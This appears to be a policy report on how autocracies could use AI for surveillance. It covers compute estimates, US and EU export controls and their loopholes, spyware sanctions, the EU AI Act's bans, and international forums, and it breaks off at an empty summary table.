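A security agency could download a model with 8 billion parameters and use it to sort a million messages of 50 tokens each, which would take about 8 × 10¹⁷ operations. If an H200 chip performs 400 trillion operations per second in practice, it would finish in a little over half an hour, and about 23 of these chips could sort a billion messages a day. Export controls are unlikely to keep 23 chips out of a country, and the agency could use a larger number of older ones instead.

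Investigating each person in detail would take far more chips. If AI agents ran on a model with 200 billion parameters and processed 10 million tokens of records and reasoning per suspect, one H200 would need almost three hours for each person. An agency investigating a million people every day would therefore need about 116,000 H200s. That is thousands of times the number needed to sort messages, though better software could cut it by a factor of ten or more. A shortage of chips could plausibly make investigations on this scale impractical, but the Commerce Department approved more than 116,000 chips for Tencent alone.

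Even a real chip shortage might not hinder the police much, because an autocrat can decide who goes without and will probably cut off universities and start-ups before the security services. Chip controls are therefore a weak tool against everyday surveillance, and broad ones do serious harm to people who have done nothing wrong by taking away computing power they could use to run a business or get around censorship.

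The case for export controls is stronger for the extreme form of the risk, in which machines replace the officials, police and soldiers a ruler depends on. That would probably take very capable models and enough chips to run millions of copies of them. A government that downloaded an open model would still need the chips. If controls delayed this by a few years, they would give people inside the country more time to use the leverage they still have, and democracies more time to prepare. But the delay depends on keeping chips from every autocracy that might build such a system, and the United States is now selling chips to some of them.

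## What limits exist on selling AI surveillance tools to repressive governments?

The United States and the European Union both restrict some sales of surveillance technology because buyers might use it against their own people. Most of these restrictions apply only to particular organisations or listed equipment, and often don't cover AI systems such as facial recognition. The restrictions also don't bind China, which exports more surveillance AI than any other country.

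### Who sells to whom

Customs statistics don't record trade in surveillance AI, because the international system for classifying goods has no code for it. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, therefore searched company announcements and news reports for deals from 2008 to 2021. They started with a Carnegie Endowment bibliography on AI surveillance and added companies from a financial database. Software picked out possible deals, and research assistants checked them. The search found 1,636 deals, in which companies from 36 countries sold to buyers in 136 countries.

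Chinese companies made 250 of these deals, about 15% of the total, and American companies made 215, or 13%. China also led in "smart city" systems, which connect a city's cameras and sensors, with 158 deals compared with Germany's 124.

The researchers then used a standard index of political institutions to divide the 100 largest economies into two groups, with mature democracies in one and autocracies and weak democracies in the other. The table shows the average number of deals per country in each group.

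| Buyers | All deals | With Chinese companies | With American companies | With others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 mature democracies | 18.2 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 14.2 |
| 52 autocracies and weak democracies | 8.5 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 5.5 |

Autocracies and weak democracies made about 65% of their deals with companies from neither China nor the United States. A complete ban on American sales would have directly affected fewer than a tenth of their deals.

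Raw counts can mislead, because mature democracies tend to be richer and buy more of most technologies. To allow for this, Beraja and colleagues compared China's sales of surveillance AI with its sales of other advanced products, such as robots and genomic equipment:

chance of a trade link = β₁ × (buyer is an autocracy or weak democracy) + β₂ × (product is surveillance AI) + β₃ × (both) + controls

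where the controls include the size of the buyer's economy and its distance from China. A positive β₃ means that China's AI sales lean towards autocracies and weak democracies more than its other sales do. The estimate was 0.22, or 22 percentage points, with a 95% range from about 2 to 42 points. For American exports it was close to zero, with a range from about −17 to 14 points. Because the two ranges overlap, the evidence that China's sales lean towards these buyers is stronger than the evidence that China differs from the United States.

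Autocracies and weak democracies also bought more surveillance AI from China in years when they had more unrest. Mature democracies did not, and purchases of other advanced technology showed no such pattern. The quality of elections tended to fall in the same years. That doesn't show that the technology weakened the elections, since a frightened government might buy it and harass the opposition at the same time. *Exporting the surveillance state via trade in AI*, an earlier version of the study, argued that governments should regulate this trade like the trade in other products whose harm spreads across borders.

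The data omit secret sales, and American companies may be less willing than Chinese ones to announce deals with autocracies. The researchers got similar results when they excluded the United States from their comparison of China with the rest of the world, but that can't show how many American deals they missed. The data also include very different kinds of contracts. One is a German company's sale of security equipment for the bridge between Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao, which has little in common with a system for tracking dissidents.

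### American technology in China's police systems

A count of finished systems also leaves out their parts and the companies that helped design them. The Associated Press (2025) found that over 25 years American companies "to a large degree designed and built China's surveillance state". They sold billions of dollars of technology to Chinese police, government agencies and surveillance companies, despite repeated warnings from Congress and the press. Reporters spoke to more than 100 sources and obtained several leaks of internal and classified documents (*How the AP uncovered US big tech's role*, 2025).

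IBM began working in 2009 with Huadi, a Chinese defence contractor, on predictive policing for the "Golden Shield", a national police computer project, according to Slashdot's summary of an Associated Press investigation, *US Tech Companies Enabled the Surveillance and Detention of Hundreds of Thousands*. Intel and Nvidia later helped China's three biggest surveillance companies add AI to their cameras. AP's *Takeaways from AP's investigation* also describes marketing material from IBM, Dell, Cisco and Seagate that used Chinese police terms such as "stability maintenance" and "abnormal gatherings". This material makes it hard to argue that the companies didn't foresee political uses of their products.

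IBM, Dell, Cisco and Seagate replied that they follow all relevant laws. That may well be true, and if so, the laws are inadequate. After the 1989 killings in Beijing, Congress suspended export licences for crime-control equipment to China, but the suspension didn't cover the ordinary servers and hard drives that a modern police database needs.

It's hard to judge how much of China's system would exist without American help. The Associated Press reports that Chinese companies have built on the American technology and in some cases replaced it, so stricter rules would probably achieve less today than they would have in 2009.

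Members of Congress have tried to tighten the law several times. The Global Online Freedom Act first appeared in 2006, and later versions would have limited exports of surveillance and censorship technology to governments that heavily restrict the internet, but Congress never passed it. In September 2024 the House passed an earlier version of the Remote Access Security Act, the pending bill on renting chips abroad, but the Senate didn't pass it before the session ended.

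### The Xinjiang blacklist

In October 2019 the Commerce Department put 28 Chinese organisations on the Entity List for their part in the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Twenty were police bodies and eight were companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the facial-recognition developers SenseTime and Megvii.

Sending these organisations an item covered by US export rules requires a licence, even if the item could go to another Chinese buyer without one. For most items, officials refuse the licence by default. By July 2024 the bureau had listed 103 organisations worldwide on human rights grounds, according to the Federal Register's *Export Administration Regulations* (2024).

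The Entity List is the strongest American measure against surveillance companies because it is based on a company's conduct rather than on how officials classify its products. But it controls only what a listed company can buy from America. Hikvision, a listed company, can still sell cameras to any police force that wants them, as long as it can make them without the restricted American parts. Its revenue rose from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to about 92 billion in 2024, though it might have grown faster without the listing.

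U.S. officials also have to know which organizations to list. They may never notice a police force in a small autocracy, and a company can set up a new subsidiary faster than a government can investigate it.

### The American proposals of July 2024

If a buyer isn't on a blacklist, the US Commerce Department reviews a sale for human rights concerns only when the sale needs a licence, and facial-recognition software often doesn't need one. In July 2020 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security asked the public whether to require one. Half of the 22 commenters preferred controls based on the buyer or the use, because companies sell the same technology for airports and keyless cars, and a list of products soon goes out of date.

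Four years later the bureau proposed to do some of both. Exporters would need a licence to send any item on the Commerce Control List, the main US list of controlled products, to a "foreign-security end user" in a country under a US arms embargo or on the US list of state sponsors of terrorism. The term covered any body with the power to arrest, detain, monitor, search or use force, from a national ministry to a town police station. It also included contractors, prisons, labour camps and data centres that do such work. Officials would refuse a licence by default if the sale posed an unacceptable risk of human rights abuse.

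The bureau also wanted its crime-control list to include facial-recognition systems specially designed for mass surveillance and crowd scanning, but not those that only unlock a phone, car or building. This control would have applied to many more countries than the police rule, including some that have good relations with the United States.

A related proposal on sales to foreign armies went further, covering all items subject to US export rules that were going to the armed forces of an embargoed country, according to a summary by the Bureau of Industry and Security. For the same country's police, the human rights proposal covered only items on the control list. Sellers would still not have needed a licence to supply the police with general-purpose products that weren't on the list.

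The police rule would also have left out Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, because none is under a US arms embargo. The bureau expected its human rights proposals to bring fewer than 200 licence applications. That is a small burden for industry, but it also suggests the rules would have affected few sales.

The bureau extended the deadline for comments to 15 October 2024, three weeks before the presidential election. A public tracker of federal regulations still lists the proposal as a proposed rule. So American officials have described the problem in detail and drafted a remedy, but they haven't put it into force.

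### Europe's clause for unlisted tools

Under the EU's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021, companies always need a licence to export certain listed tools for intercepting phone calls, monitoring internet traffic, breaking into devices or extracting their contents. Facial recognition is not on the list, but Article 5 allows governments to control unlisted surveillance tools.

Under Article 5, a company needs a licence if a national authority tells it that a product may be for internal repression or serious human rights violations. A company must also alert the authority if its own checks make it "aware" that the buyer intends such a use. The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024) define awareness as positive knowledge of the intended misuse, so suspicion isn't enough.

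That gives a company little reason to investigate its customers closely, because the more it learns, the more likely it is to lose the sale. The guidelines are meant to counter this by requiring companies to take steps to find out, and the German export authority warns that deliberate ignorance may count as awareness. But the system still relies heavily on sellers to report their own customers.

The narrow definition of a surveillance tool is another problem. Article 5 covers only items "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons", and under the guidelines, covert surveillance must be the main purpose of the design. Street cameras don't count, even high-resolution ones. Software that searches stored video for faces might count, and so might a whole system that combines cameras with AI.

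SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies conflict and the arms trade, doubts that facial recognition would qualify if it used images from visible cameras. The guidelines leave some room to argue otherwise, because they treat surveillance in a public place as potentially covert if the authorities use the images for a purpose that people don't know about. But a government that openly scans crowds for dissidents might escape the clause because it doesn't hide the cameras, even though this openness can make the technology more frightening to protesters.

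SIPRI found in 2024 that authorities and companies had made little use of the clause, probably because exporters were unsure how to apply it. Businesses had asked for worked examples, but the final guidelines contain none. The licence figures for that year are consistent with this finding. Of the 320 applications that the European Commission counted, 233 were for phone interception systems, 46 for software that monitors communications and 18 for tools related to intrusion software. Only 23 were for anything else, including all unlisted products, so very few companies can have applied to export facial recognition, although some of the listed tools may contain AI.

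The EU has firmer rules for a few countries. Its sanctions have restricted exports of certain surveillance equipment to Belarus, Iran, Syria, Myanmar and Venezuela, whether or not the exporter knows what a particular customer plans to do with it.

### What European governments approve

How strictly a licensing rule limits sales depends on the officials who apply it. In 2024, EU governments approved about 96% of the surveillance tool applications they decided on. That could be reasonable if most buyers were democracies with independent courts, but the Commission lists 71 destinations without saying which tools went to each.

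Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) tried to fill this gap with freedom of information requests to all 27 member states. The replies were incomplete, but they showed exports of surveillance technology from Bulgaria to Azerbaijan and from Poland to Rwanda. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the Polish sale was for systems that listen in on phone calls, and Bulgarian companies sold surveillance tools to more than twenty countries, including the United Arab Emirates.

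Some of these sales may predate the current rules, because Human Rights Watch's *Bulgaria Licensed Surveillance Exports to Rights Violators* (2026) covers licences from 2018 to 2023 and the regulation took effect in September 2021. The records show that EU governments knowingly approved sales to countries with well-documented histories of repression, but they do not prove that Azerbaijan or Rwanda used a particular European system against a particular critic.

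EU rules on arms require a government to refuse an export if there is a "clear risk" that the buyer will use it for internal repression. For surveillance tools, the government only has to consider that risk and may then approve the sale. A stricter duty to refuse would be easy to write, but officials would still have to decide what counts as a clear risk.

The Commission told Human Rights Watch that it reports products and destinations separately because so few companies export these tools that combined figures could identify them. Quartz also quotes a spokesperson who accepted that export controls need periodic revision. Human Rights Watch replies that the regulation requires the Commission to publish the combined information, and that governments can give a product type and a destination without naming the seller. In a market with two or three sellers, competitors might still guess the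 name, but that seems a small drawback compared with the benefit of letting the public see who is supplying a foreign secret police.

The rules may soon change. The Commission ran a public consultation until 15 October 2026 on whether the regulation is still fit for purpose. MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026) reports that the Commission thinks the regulation may need to address new security threats and reduce paperwork for businesses. Neither aim would necessarily make it harder to sell surveillance tools to a repressive government.

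### Agreements between exporting countries

If one country refuses a sale, a company in another may make it, so exporting countries have tried to coordinate. Their main forum is the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 governments agree on common lists of arms and dual-use items. In 2013 they added intrusion software and internet surveillance systems, after security forces in North Africa were found to have European tools. The EU based its own list on these decisions.

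The arrangement isn't legally binding, and China isn't a member. Each member government decides how to apply the lists and can approve a sale that another has refused. Members decide by consensus, so Russia, which is a member, can block additions. In 2024, SIPRI thought political divisions made it unlikely that members would soon add tools for hacking into mobile phone networks, even though these are much easier to define than facial recognition.

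In December 2021, the United States, Australia, Denmark and Norway announced the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative, an attempt to work with a smaller group of governments. In March 2023, about two dozen governments endorsed its voluntary code of conduct, promising to consider human rights when they review exports of surveillance tools and to share information about risks. The code doesn't require them to refuse any export, but it could still help a licensing officer learn from a colleague abroad that, for example, a ministry has been hacking journalists' phones.

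Governments can do much more without consensus when they want to. The European Commission reports that 39 governments adopted substantially similar export controls against Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They didn't need Russia's agreement or a new treaty. But a war in Europe created unusual political will, and those controls aimed to weaken an army. No comparable coalition has formed to keep facial recognition from repressive governments' police forces.

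### Ways around the rules

Export controls began with physical goods, but much surveillance AI is a service. A police force can send photographs to a server in another country and get back a list of names without any camera or program crossing the border. US rules generally treat this access as a service, not an export. The new US rule on rented chips applies only to large amounts of computing power, and a face search needs very little.

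In December 2022, Congress allowed the Commerce Department to control the work Americans do for foreign security services, even if they ship nothing. Under the July 2024 proposal, an American engineer would have needed a licence to support foreign police forces that the department had specifically marked on the Entity List, but could have gone on helping any it had not marked.

New software can change what a product does after it is sold. Suppose a European company sells a city 5,000 ordinary street cameras, which don't need a licence under Article 5. Two years later, the city's police download a program that matches faces against a list of opposition members. The program might need a licence if its maker knows about the list, but it may come from a different company in a different country, and the cameras are already installed.

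Resellers make it harder to know who the customer is. The EU guidelines encourage exporters to check distributors as well as final users, and to watch for signs that a product will end up somewhere else. But the guidelines recommend this only "to the extent possible", and a distributor in a country with a good reputation may not want to reveal its clients.

Components are harder still to control. Under the EU guidelines, exporters should consider whether a product could become part of a repressive system. SIPRI gives the example of deep packet inspection, which examines the contents of internet traffic. Companies use it to block cyberattacks, but governments can also use it to spy on or censor their citizens. Requiring a licence for every such component would burden thousands of harmless buyers, while a rule limited to tools specially designed for surveillance misses many of the components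 surveillance depends on. Such a rule doesn't cover Intel's and Nvidia's work with Chinese camera companies, so that work is unrestricted unless the company or chip is already under other controls.

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI within the EU but doesn't forbid European companies to build systems for the same uses abroad. Article 5 of the EU's export law might stop such a sale if the system meets the law's definition and the seller knows what the buyer intends. Otherwise, a company could lawfully sell a foreign police force a system that its own government is banned from using.

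### What governments did about spyware

Governments have gone further against commercial spyware, which secretly takes over a phone so the operator can read messages or switch on the microphone. Spyware had a record of abuse long before the current concern about AI. In 2012, researchers found that the United Arab Emirates had used European software to target Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist who is now serving a 15-year sentence. Similar tools reached the governments of Egypt, Bahrain and Ethiopia.

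In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, on the Entity List. It added the spyware companies Intellexa and Cytrox in 2023. In March 2023 President Biden barred federal agencies from using commercial spyware that threatened US security or that foreign governments had used to abuse human rights. In 2024 the State Department began denying visas to people involved in the misuse of spyware, and the Treasury froze the American assets of Intellexa's founder.

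The blacklist cuts a company off from American technology and worries its investors. The purchasing rule takes away a rich customer, which gives a company a reason to turn down disreputable ones. Visa bans and frozen assets affect executives personally, even if they move their business to another country. None of these measures requires officials to decide whether an item was "specially designed" for surveillance.

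Sandvine, a Canadian company that sells deep packet inspection, is the best evidence that such pressure can work. The US Commerce Department blacklisted it in February 2024 because the Egyptian government had used its products to censor the internet and target activists. Sandvine said it would leave dozens of non-democratic countries, and it had left 32 by the time Commerce took it off the list that October. It is only one company, and its former customers may have found other suppliers. But it changed whom it sold to within eight months, while the EU's clause on unlisted tools had rarely been used in three years.

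Governments adopted the tougher policy partly because spyware threatened them directly. In 2023 the White House said it had identified at least 50 US officials abroad as suspected or confirmed targets. A camera network in another country's capital threatens American officials less, so there is less pressure to act. The policy has also proved easy to weaken. In December 2025 the Treasury lifted its sanctions on three people linked to Intellexa.

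The same measures could work against some sellers of AI surveillance, particularly companies that depend on Western investors, suppliers or public contracts. They would have less effect on large Chinese companies with a secure market at home. US law has barred federal agencies from buying Hikvision and Dahua equipment since 2019, mainly because of concerns about espionage. Both companies have also been on the US Entity List since that year, but they still sell to police.

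## What have Europe, other democracies and international bodies done?

The EU bans several of the AI uses that autocracies are best known for, but the ban protects only people in Europe. For people living under autocracies, the EU and other democracies have mostly produced export rules, voluntary codes and modest grants. Global bodies have done the least, partly because their members include the governments they would have to criticise.

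### What the EU bans at home

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine practices that the EU's main AI law prohibits. An autocrat would have an obvious use for five of them:

- scoring people on their social behaviour and treating them worse for a low score
- predicting that a particular person will commit a crime
- collecting faces in bulk from the internet or security cameras to build a facial-recognition database
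- using a person's face or other biometric data to infer protected characteristics, such as political opinions or religion
- identifying people in public places in real time for the police

Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025. The ninth, on apps that create sexual images of people without their consent, followed on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). A company that breaks a ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But each member state decides how far its regulators can fine public bodies, including police forces.

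Some of the bans are narrower than they sound. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2024), a guide by the law firm WilmerHale, explains that the ban on predicting crime covers only predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may still use software to help assess whether someone took part in a crime if verifiable facts already link the person to it. WilmerHale also notes that the Act restricts police use of live facial recognition but not its sale.

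According to *Article 5*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, the police may use live facial recognition for three purposes: to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as kidnapping, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in certain crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. The Act lists those crimes, and joining a peaceful demonstration isn't one of them. A member state must pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions. The police must also assess the effect on people's rights and get approval from a court or an independent authority, though in an emergency they can start first and apply within 24 hours.

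Police could try to avoid these conditions by recording a march and searching the video the next day to identify who attended. The ban doesn't cover such a search because it isn't in real time. The Act instead classes it as "high-risk", which generally means that police need approval within 48 hours and can search only if there is a link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person. The weaker rule for recorded video is a serious gap, because someone who fears arrest for attending a protest has little reason to care whether the software finds them the same day or the next.

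The rule for recorded video isn't in force yet either. In July 2026 the EU postponed the requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They were due to apply in August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. The two European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one of the standards companies were waiting for. Until the rules apply, data protection law still limits how police can use people's facial data, but it lacks the AI Act's specific test for searching recorded video.

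The bans also don't bind every member state equally. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Prohibited practices* that the police-related bans rest on the EU's power over data protection, while the others rest on its power over the single market. The legal basis matters because Denmark has opted out of EU rules on policing, so the ban on live facial recognition by police doesn't bind it.

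### The national security exemption

The Act doesn't apply to AI that a government uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", in the words of Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. The Act therefore covers the police's use of a face-matching system that an intelligence service shares with them for ordinary criminal cases, but it doesn't cover a system the service keeps to itself, whatever that system does.

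An analysis on the German legal site Verfassungsblog argues that national security and public security are hard to tell apart in practice, and that the Act's failure to address this creates legal uncertainty. A government that called its domestic critics extremists could exploit this uncertainty by having an intelligence service monitor them. National constitutions and the European Convention on Human Rights would still apply, and people could go to court, but only if they found out they were being monitored.

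Under this exemption, the EU's AI law leaves Germany's parliament to decide how the country's intelligence services may use AI. In November 2026 the Bundestag passed a reform that gives them new AI powers. Buchheim and Harnisch (2026), in *Anything goes in der „Zeitenwende“?*, criticise the bill for treating the urgency of Germany's security situation as a "magic formula" that excuses it from the usual standards for responsible government decisions. They also object to the way it restrains the foreign and domestic services differently, because they think the domestic service needs stricter control.

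### What the EU does about autocracies abroad

In November 2025 the European Commission announced the European Democracy Shield, a package of plans to protect elections, the media and public debate. It proposed a European Centre for Democratic Resilience, where governments that choose to take part can share information about foreign manipulation. It also included a network of fact-checkers and guidance on using AI in elections.

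The Shield is in large part a response to autocracies, most obviously Russia, but it protects European voters, not the people living under those regimes. A fact-checker in Warsaw who exposes a fake video made in Moscow helps Poles but does almost nothing for a Russian whom a street camera has identified on the way to a demonstration.

The EU's main measures for people living under autocracies are export rules, sanctions and funding. Its €1.5 billion programme for human rights and democracy abroad runs from 2021 to 2027 and includes the challenges of digital technology among its priorities. It pays for work such as emergency help for activists and support for independent media. The budget averages about €210 million a year to address every kind of abuse worldwide, and the headline figure doesn't separate out spending on AI. The programme can still meet urgent needs that export rules can't,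 such as a dissident's need for a safer phone or a plane ticket.

### National AI strategies

In most democracies, a ministry responsible for industry or technology writes the AI strategy, and the strategy reflects this. The United Kingdom's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 makes 50 recommendations on matters such as data centres, skills and the use of AI in public services, but none on foreign governments' use of AI against their own people. A month later the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on freedom of speech. Ministers probably wanted to reassure people who feared that the institute would police models' output, but the decision also makes government testers less likely to study automated censorship.

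The United Kingdom has a binding measure against some digital repression that its AI plan does not mention. Officials must refuse an export licence if there is a clear risk that the buyer will use the goods for internal repression. This rule covers surveillance tools on the control lists as well as arms, whereas the EU requires such a refusal only for arms.

Germany's government has had advice on the subject. Voelsen and Schade (2026) warn in *KI als Risiko für die Demokratie* that AI threatens to promote digital authoritarianism. The German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP), which advises the government and parliament, published their four-page paper on 16 October. Earlier, Teo and Bukovska (2025) examined in *Safeguarding Democracy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* what AI's effects on democracy mean for GIZ, the agency that carries out much of Germany's foreign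 aid. GIZ commissioned the brief, which came out in April, on behalf of the development ministry. It makes sense for an aid agency to consider this, because aid workers already run projects with courts, journalists and local governments in countries where democracy is weak.

The German government put the economy first when it presented its AI plans at the annual digital summit in early November. The digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, launched "KI-Nation Deutschland 2030", a set of targets and measures agreed between ministries. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, a Berlin digital rights group, dismisses it as more of a report than a real strategy in the title of *Mehr Bericht als echte Strategie* (2026). According to Menhard's *KI-Torschlusspanik* (2026), AI as a driver of the economy was the summit's dominant theme, and companies were especially interested in selling to public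 authorities.

Chancellor Friedrich Merz told the summit that AI policy is social policy and that Germany should shape the change in line with its values. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *KI als Gesellschaftspolitik* (2026) welcomed this but replied that the government's digital policy is mainly industrial policy, and that critics and civil society were barely represented at the event. Acting on Germany's values could include helping people who resist a surveillance state, but it could equally mean buying German software.

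Japan, Australia, Canada and India have also put most of their effort into developing AI and using it at home. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) describes Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 as relying on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, without penalties for private companies. The last of the nine actions in Australia's National AI Plan, from December 2025, is to work with other countries on global norms. Canada began its strategy in 2017 with money for research institutes and later promised up to C$2 billion for computing power. The IndiaAI Mission pays for chips, data, training and start-ups.

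The four governments do address the problem outside these strategies. Australia helped to start the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative, and Canada and Japan endorsed its code of conduct. India joined the G7 countries in a 2021 statement that warned of rising authoritarianism and politically motivated internet shutdowns. Their foreign ministries do this work, usually as part of human rights or cyber policy, and an official in charge of AI may never see it. This division is a problem because the people who decide which AI companies get public money aren't the ones who know which foreign police forces are looking for suppliers.

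### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, has written the first binding international treaty on AI. *Menschenrechtsrisiken in KI Systemen* (Woll, 2026) treats the treaty and the EU's AI Act as the legal basis of AI regulation in Europe. Countries outside Europe can also join, and the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel have signed.

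The treaty addresses this risk more directly than most AI agreements. Governments that join must take measures to stop AI from being used to undermine democratic institutions, including the separation of powers and the independence of judges. They must also consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban. These requirements are aimed at democratic backsliding as much as at established autocracies.

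The treaty has similar weaknesses to the AI Act. Governments don't have to apply it to activities that protect national security, although those activities must still respect international law. They can also decide how to deal with private companies that aren't working for the state. No international court enforces the treaty, but its members meet to discuss how it is being implemented.

The Council of Europe's AI treaty opened for signature on 5 September 2024. By the end of 2025, more than a dozen governments and the EU had signed it, but none had ratified it. It takes effect only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe.

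Georgia signed the treaty on the first day. Within months its government was violently suppressing protests against its decision to suspend talks on joining the EU, and police later used street cameras to identify and fine protesters. Signing the treaty doesn't legally bind a government to its detailed rules. If Georgia ratified it, citizens and courts could at least point to an obligation that the government had accepted. But the government already ignores the European Convention on Human Rights, even though that convention has a court, so a treaty without one is unlikely to change how Georgia polices protests.

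### Why global forums avoid the subject

Most United Nations (UN) agreements on AI require consensus, so a text that criticised governments for using AI to find dissidents would need the approval of governments that do this. Diplomats therefore look for wording that everyone can accept. Two easy options are to write about human rights in general or to condemn a practice in terms that let every government deny engaging in it.

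In 2021, 193 countries, including China, adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. It rejects the use of AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. Its wording goes further than the EU's AI Act, which has no general ban on mass surveillance. But the recommendation isn't binding, and a Chinese official can describe the cameras in Xinjiang as a counterterrorism measure rather than mass surveillance.

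In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote its first resolution on AI, which the United States had drafted. The resolution called on governments to stop using AI systems that they can't operate in line with human rights law, but it didn't list those systems or assign anyone to do so. UN officials can be blunter because they don't need every government's consent. In 2021 Michelle Bachelet, then the High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for a moratorium on the sale and use of AI that puts human rights at serious risk, but none followed.

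The UN's new scientific panel on AI may have a similar freedom. The General Assembly set it up in August 2025 with 40 experts who don't represent their governments. They could examine how police forces use AI without first agreeing on a text with China or Saudi Arabia. But governments discuss the panel's work at an annual meeting, and any of them can dismiss a finding it dislikes.

Global forums can also make repression easier. In 2019 Russia persuaded the UN General Assembly to start work on a treaty against cybercrime, which it adopted in December 2024. Under the treaty, governments help each other collect electronic evidence of any "serious crime", meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Human rights groups objected that some governments punish criticism that severely. A country can refuse a request if it believes the request is meant to punish someone for their political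 opinions, but an autocracy friendly to the requesting government has no reason to refuse. The EU's exception for live facial recognition has the same four-year threshold, but it applies only to a fixed list of crimes.

Global talks still have some value despite these problems. China's government is more likely to follow a text it has signed than one it hasn't, and activists in smaller countries can cite the UNESCO recommendation to their own ministers. But such texts are unlikely to stop a government from doing something it considers vital to its survival.

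### The AI summits

The AI summits began in 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, where the EU and 28 countries, including China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration. It mentions human rights but focuses on the danger that very capable models will cause serious accidents or help people carry out attacks. The British hosts wanted China to attend, and a danger that every government has reason to fear was a much better basis for an invitation than the risk of AI empowering authoritarian regimes, which many of the invited governments create.

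At the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, the EU and ten countries signed a separate declaration that mentioned protecting democratic values. China was not among them. This suggests that the choice of participants affected the text, though the declaration contained no specific measure against repression.

The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced a broad statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. Prabhakar and colleagues note that China signed it, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. The British government complained that the statement contained too little about national security and how global governance would work, but didn't ask for stronger language on repression. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the declaration of the February 2026 summit in New Delhi, which concentrated on economic development and wider access to AI.

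The summits also led to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The 2026 edition covers criminal use, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control, jobs and human autonomy. It has no chapter on how governments use AI to control their populations. This may be partly because the report deals only with general-purpose AI and much surveillance still depends on specialised software such as facial recognition, although a general-purpose language model can also read intercepted messages or decide which posts to delete. Another possible reason is that China and Saudi Arabia are among the governments that nominate members of the report's advisory panel, but the panel doesn't control what the experts write, so this may have played no part.

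The omission matters because officials use the report to decide which risks deserve research and testing. It covers very little about whether models can help an interior ministry find the organisers of a strike, compared with its extensive coverage of whether they can help someone make a pathogen.

### Smaller groups of democracies

The Freedom Online Coalition excludes most autocracies, so it can at least criticize authoritarian uses of AI. Fifteen governments founded it in 2011 to defend human rights on the internet, and it later grew to 42 members. In a November 2020 joint statement on AI and human rights, it expressed concern that states were using AI for repressive and authoritarian purposes, including unlawful surveillance and censorship. It issued a second statement on the subject in 2025. In 2023 it also agreed on principles for how governments should use surveillance technology,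 but these are voluntary.

The coalition's most practical achievement, the Digital Defenders Partnership, predates both statements. Members set it up in 2012 to give emergency grants to activists and journalists facing digital attacks. A grant might pay for a new phone, a security expert or a move to a safer place. The grants are small compared with what governments spend on surveillance, and the fund can't do much for people who don't know that anyone is watching them. But it helps people directly, whether or not the surveillance uses AI.

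Keeping such a group together is difficult. Tunisia joined as a young democracy and remained a member after President Kais Saied dissolved parliament in 2022. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States, the coalition's most powerful member, to leave it along with 65 other international bodies. The US government had also been withholding money from groups that support dissidents.

The G7, a group of seven large democracies, has dealt with both AI and repression, but separately. At their June 2025 summit in Canada, the leaders issued one statement on AI, mainly about helping businesses and governments adopt it, and another on transnational repression, in which a government threatens or spies on exiles and critics in other countries. In the second statement, the leaders promised an academy to train people to detect digital attacks of this kind. They also supported a fund, started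 by Canada and the United Kingdom, for the digital security of vulnerable groups. The two issues overlap, because exiles will increasingly be targets of AI. A foreign agency can use it to search thousands of social media accounts for an exile's relatives.

Democracies have been more willing to cooperate against spyware, which threatens their own officials. In 2024 the United Kingdom and France launched the Pall Mall Process, a series of talks on commercial hacking tools. The following year, more than 20 governments endorsed a code of practice. The code is voluntary, but it covers what governments buy as well as what companies sell. Under a similar code for facial recognition, police forces in democracies could agree not to buy from companies that also supply repressive governments.

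The newest grouping, Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025, brings together countries that matter to the supply of chips and AI, regardless of how they govern. In Just Security's *Key Trends that Will Shape Tech Policy in 2026*, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment describes it as an attempt to build a "coalition of capabilities". Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined within weeks of the launch. An agreement to secure chip factories doesn't need democratic members, but including Gulf monarchies makes the group a poor place to discuss how such governments use the chips.

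The table shows the highest level of policy attention each government or body has reached. It includes measures against digital repression generally, because so few are specific to AI.

| Government or body | Highest level | Main example |
|---|---|---|
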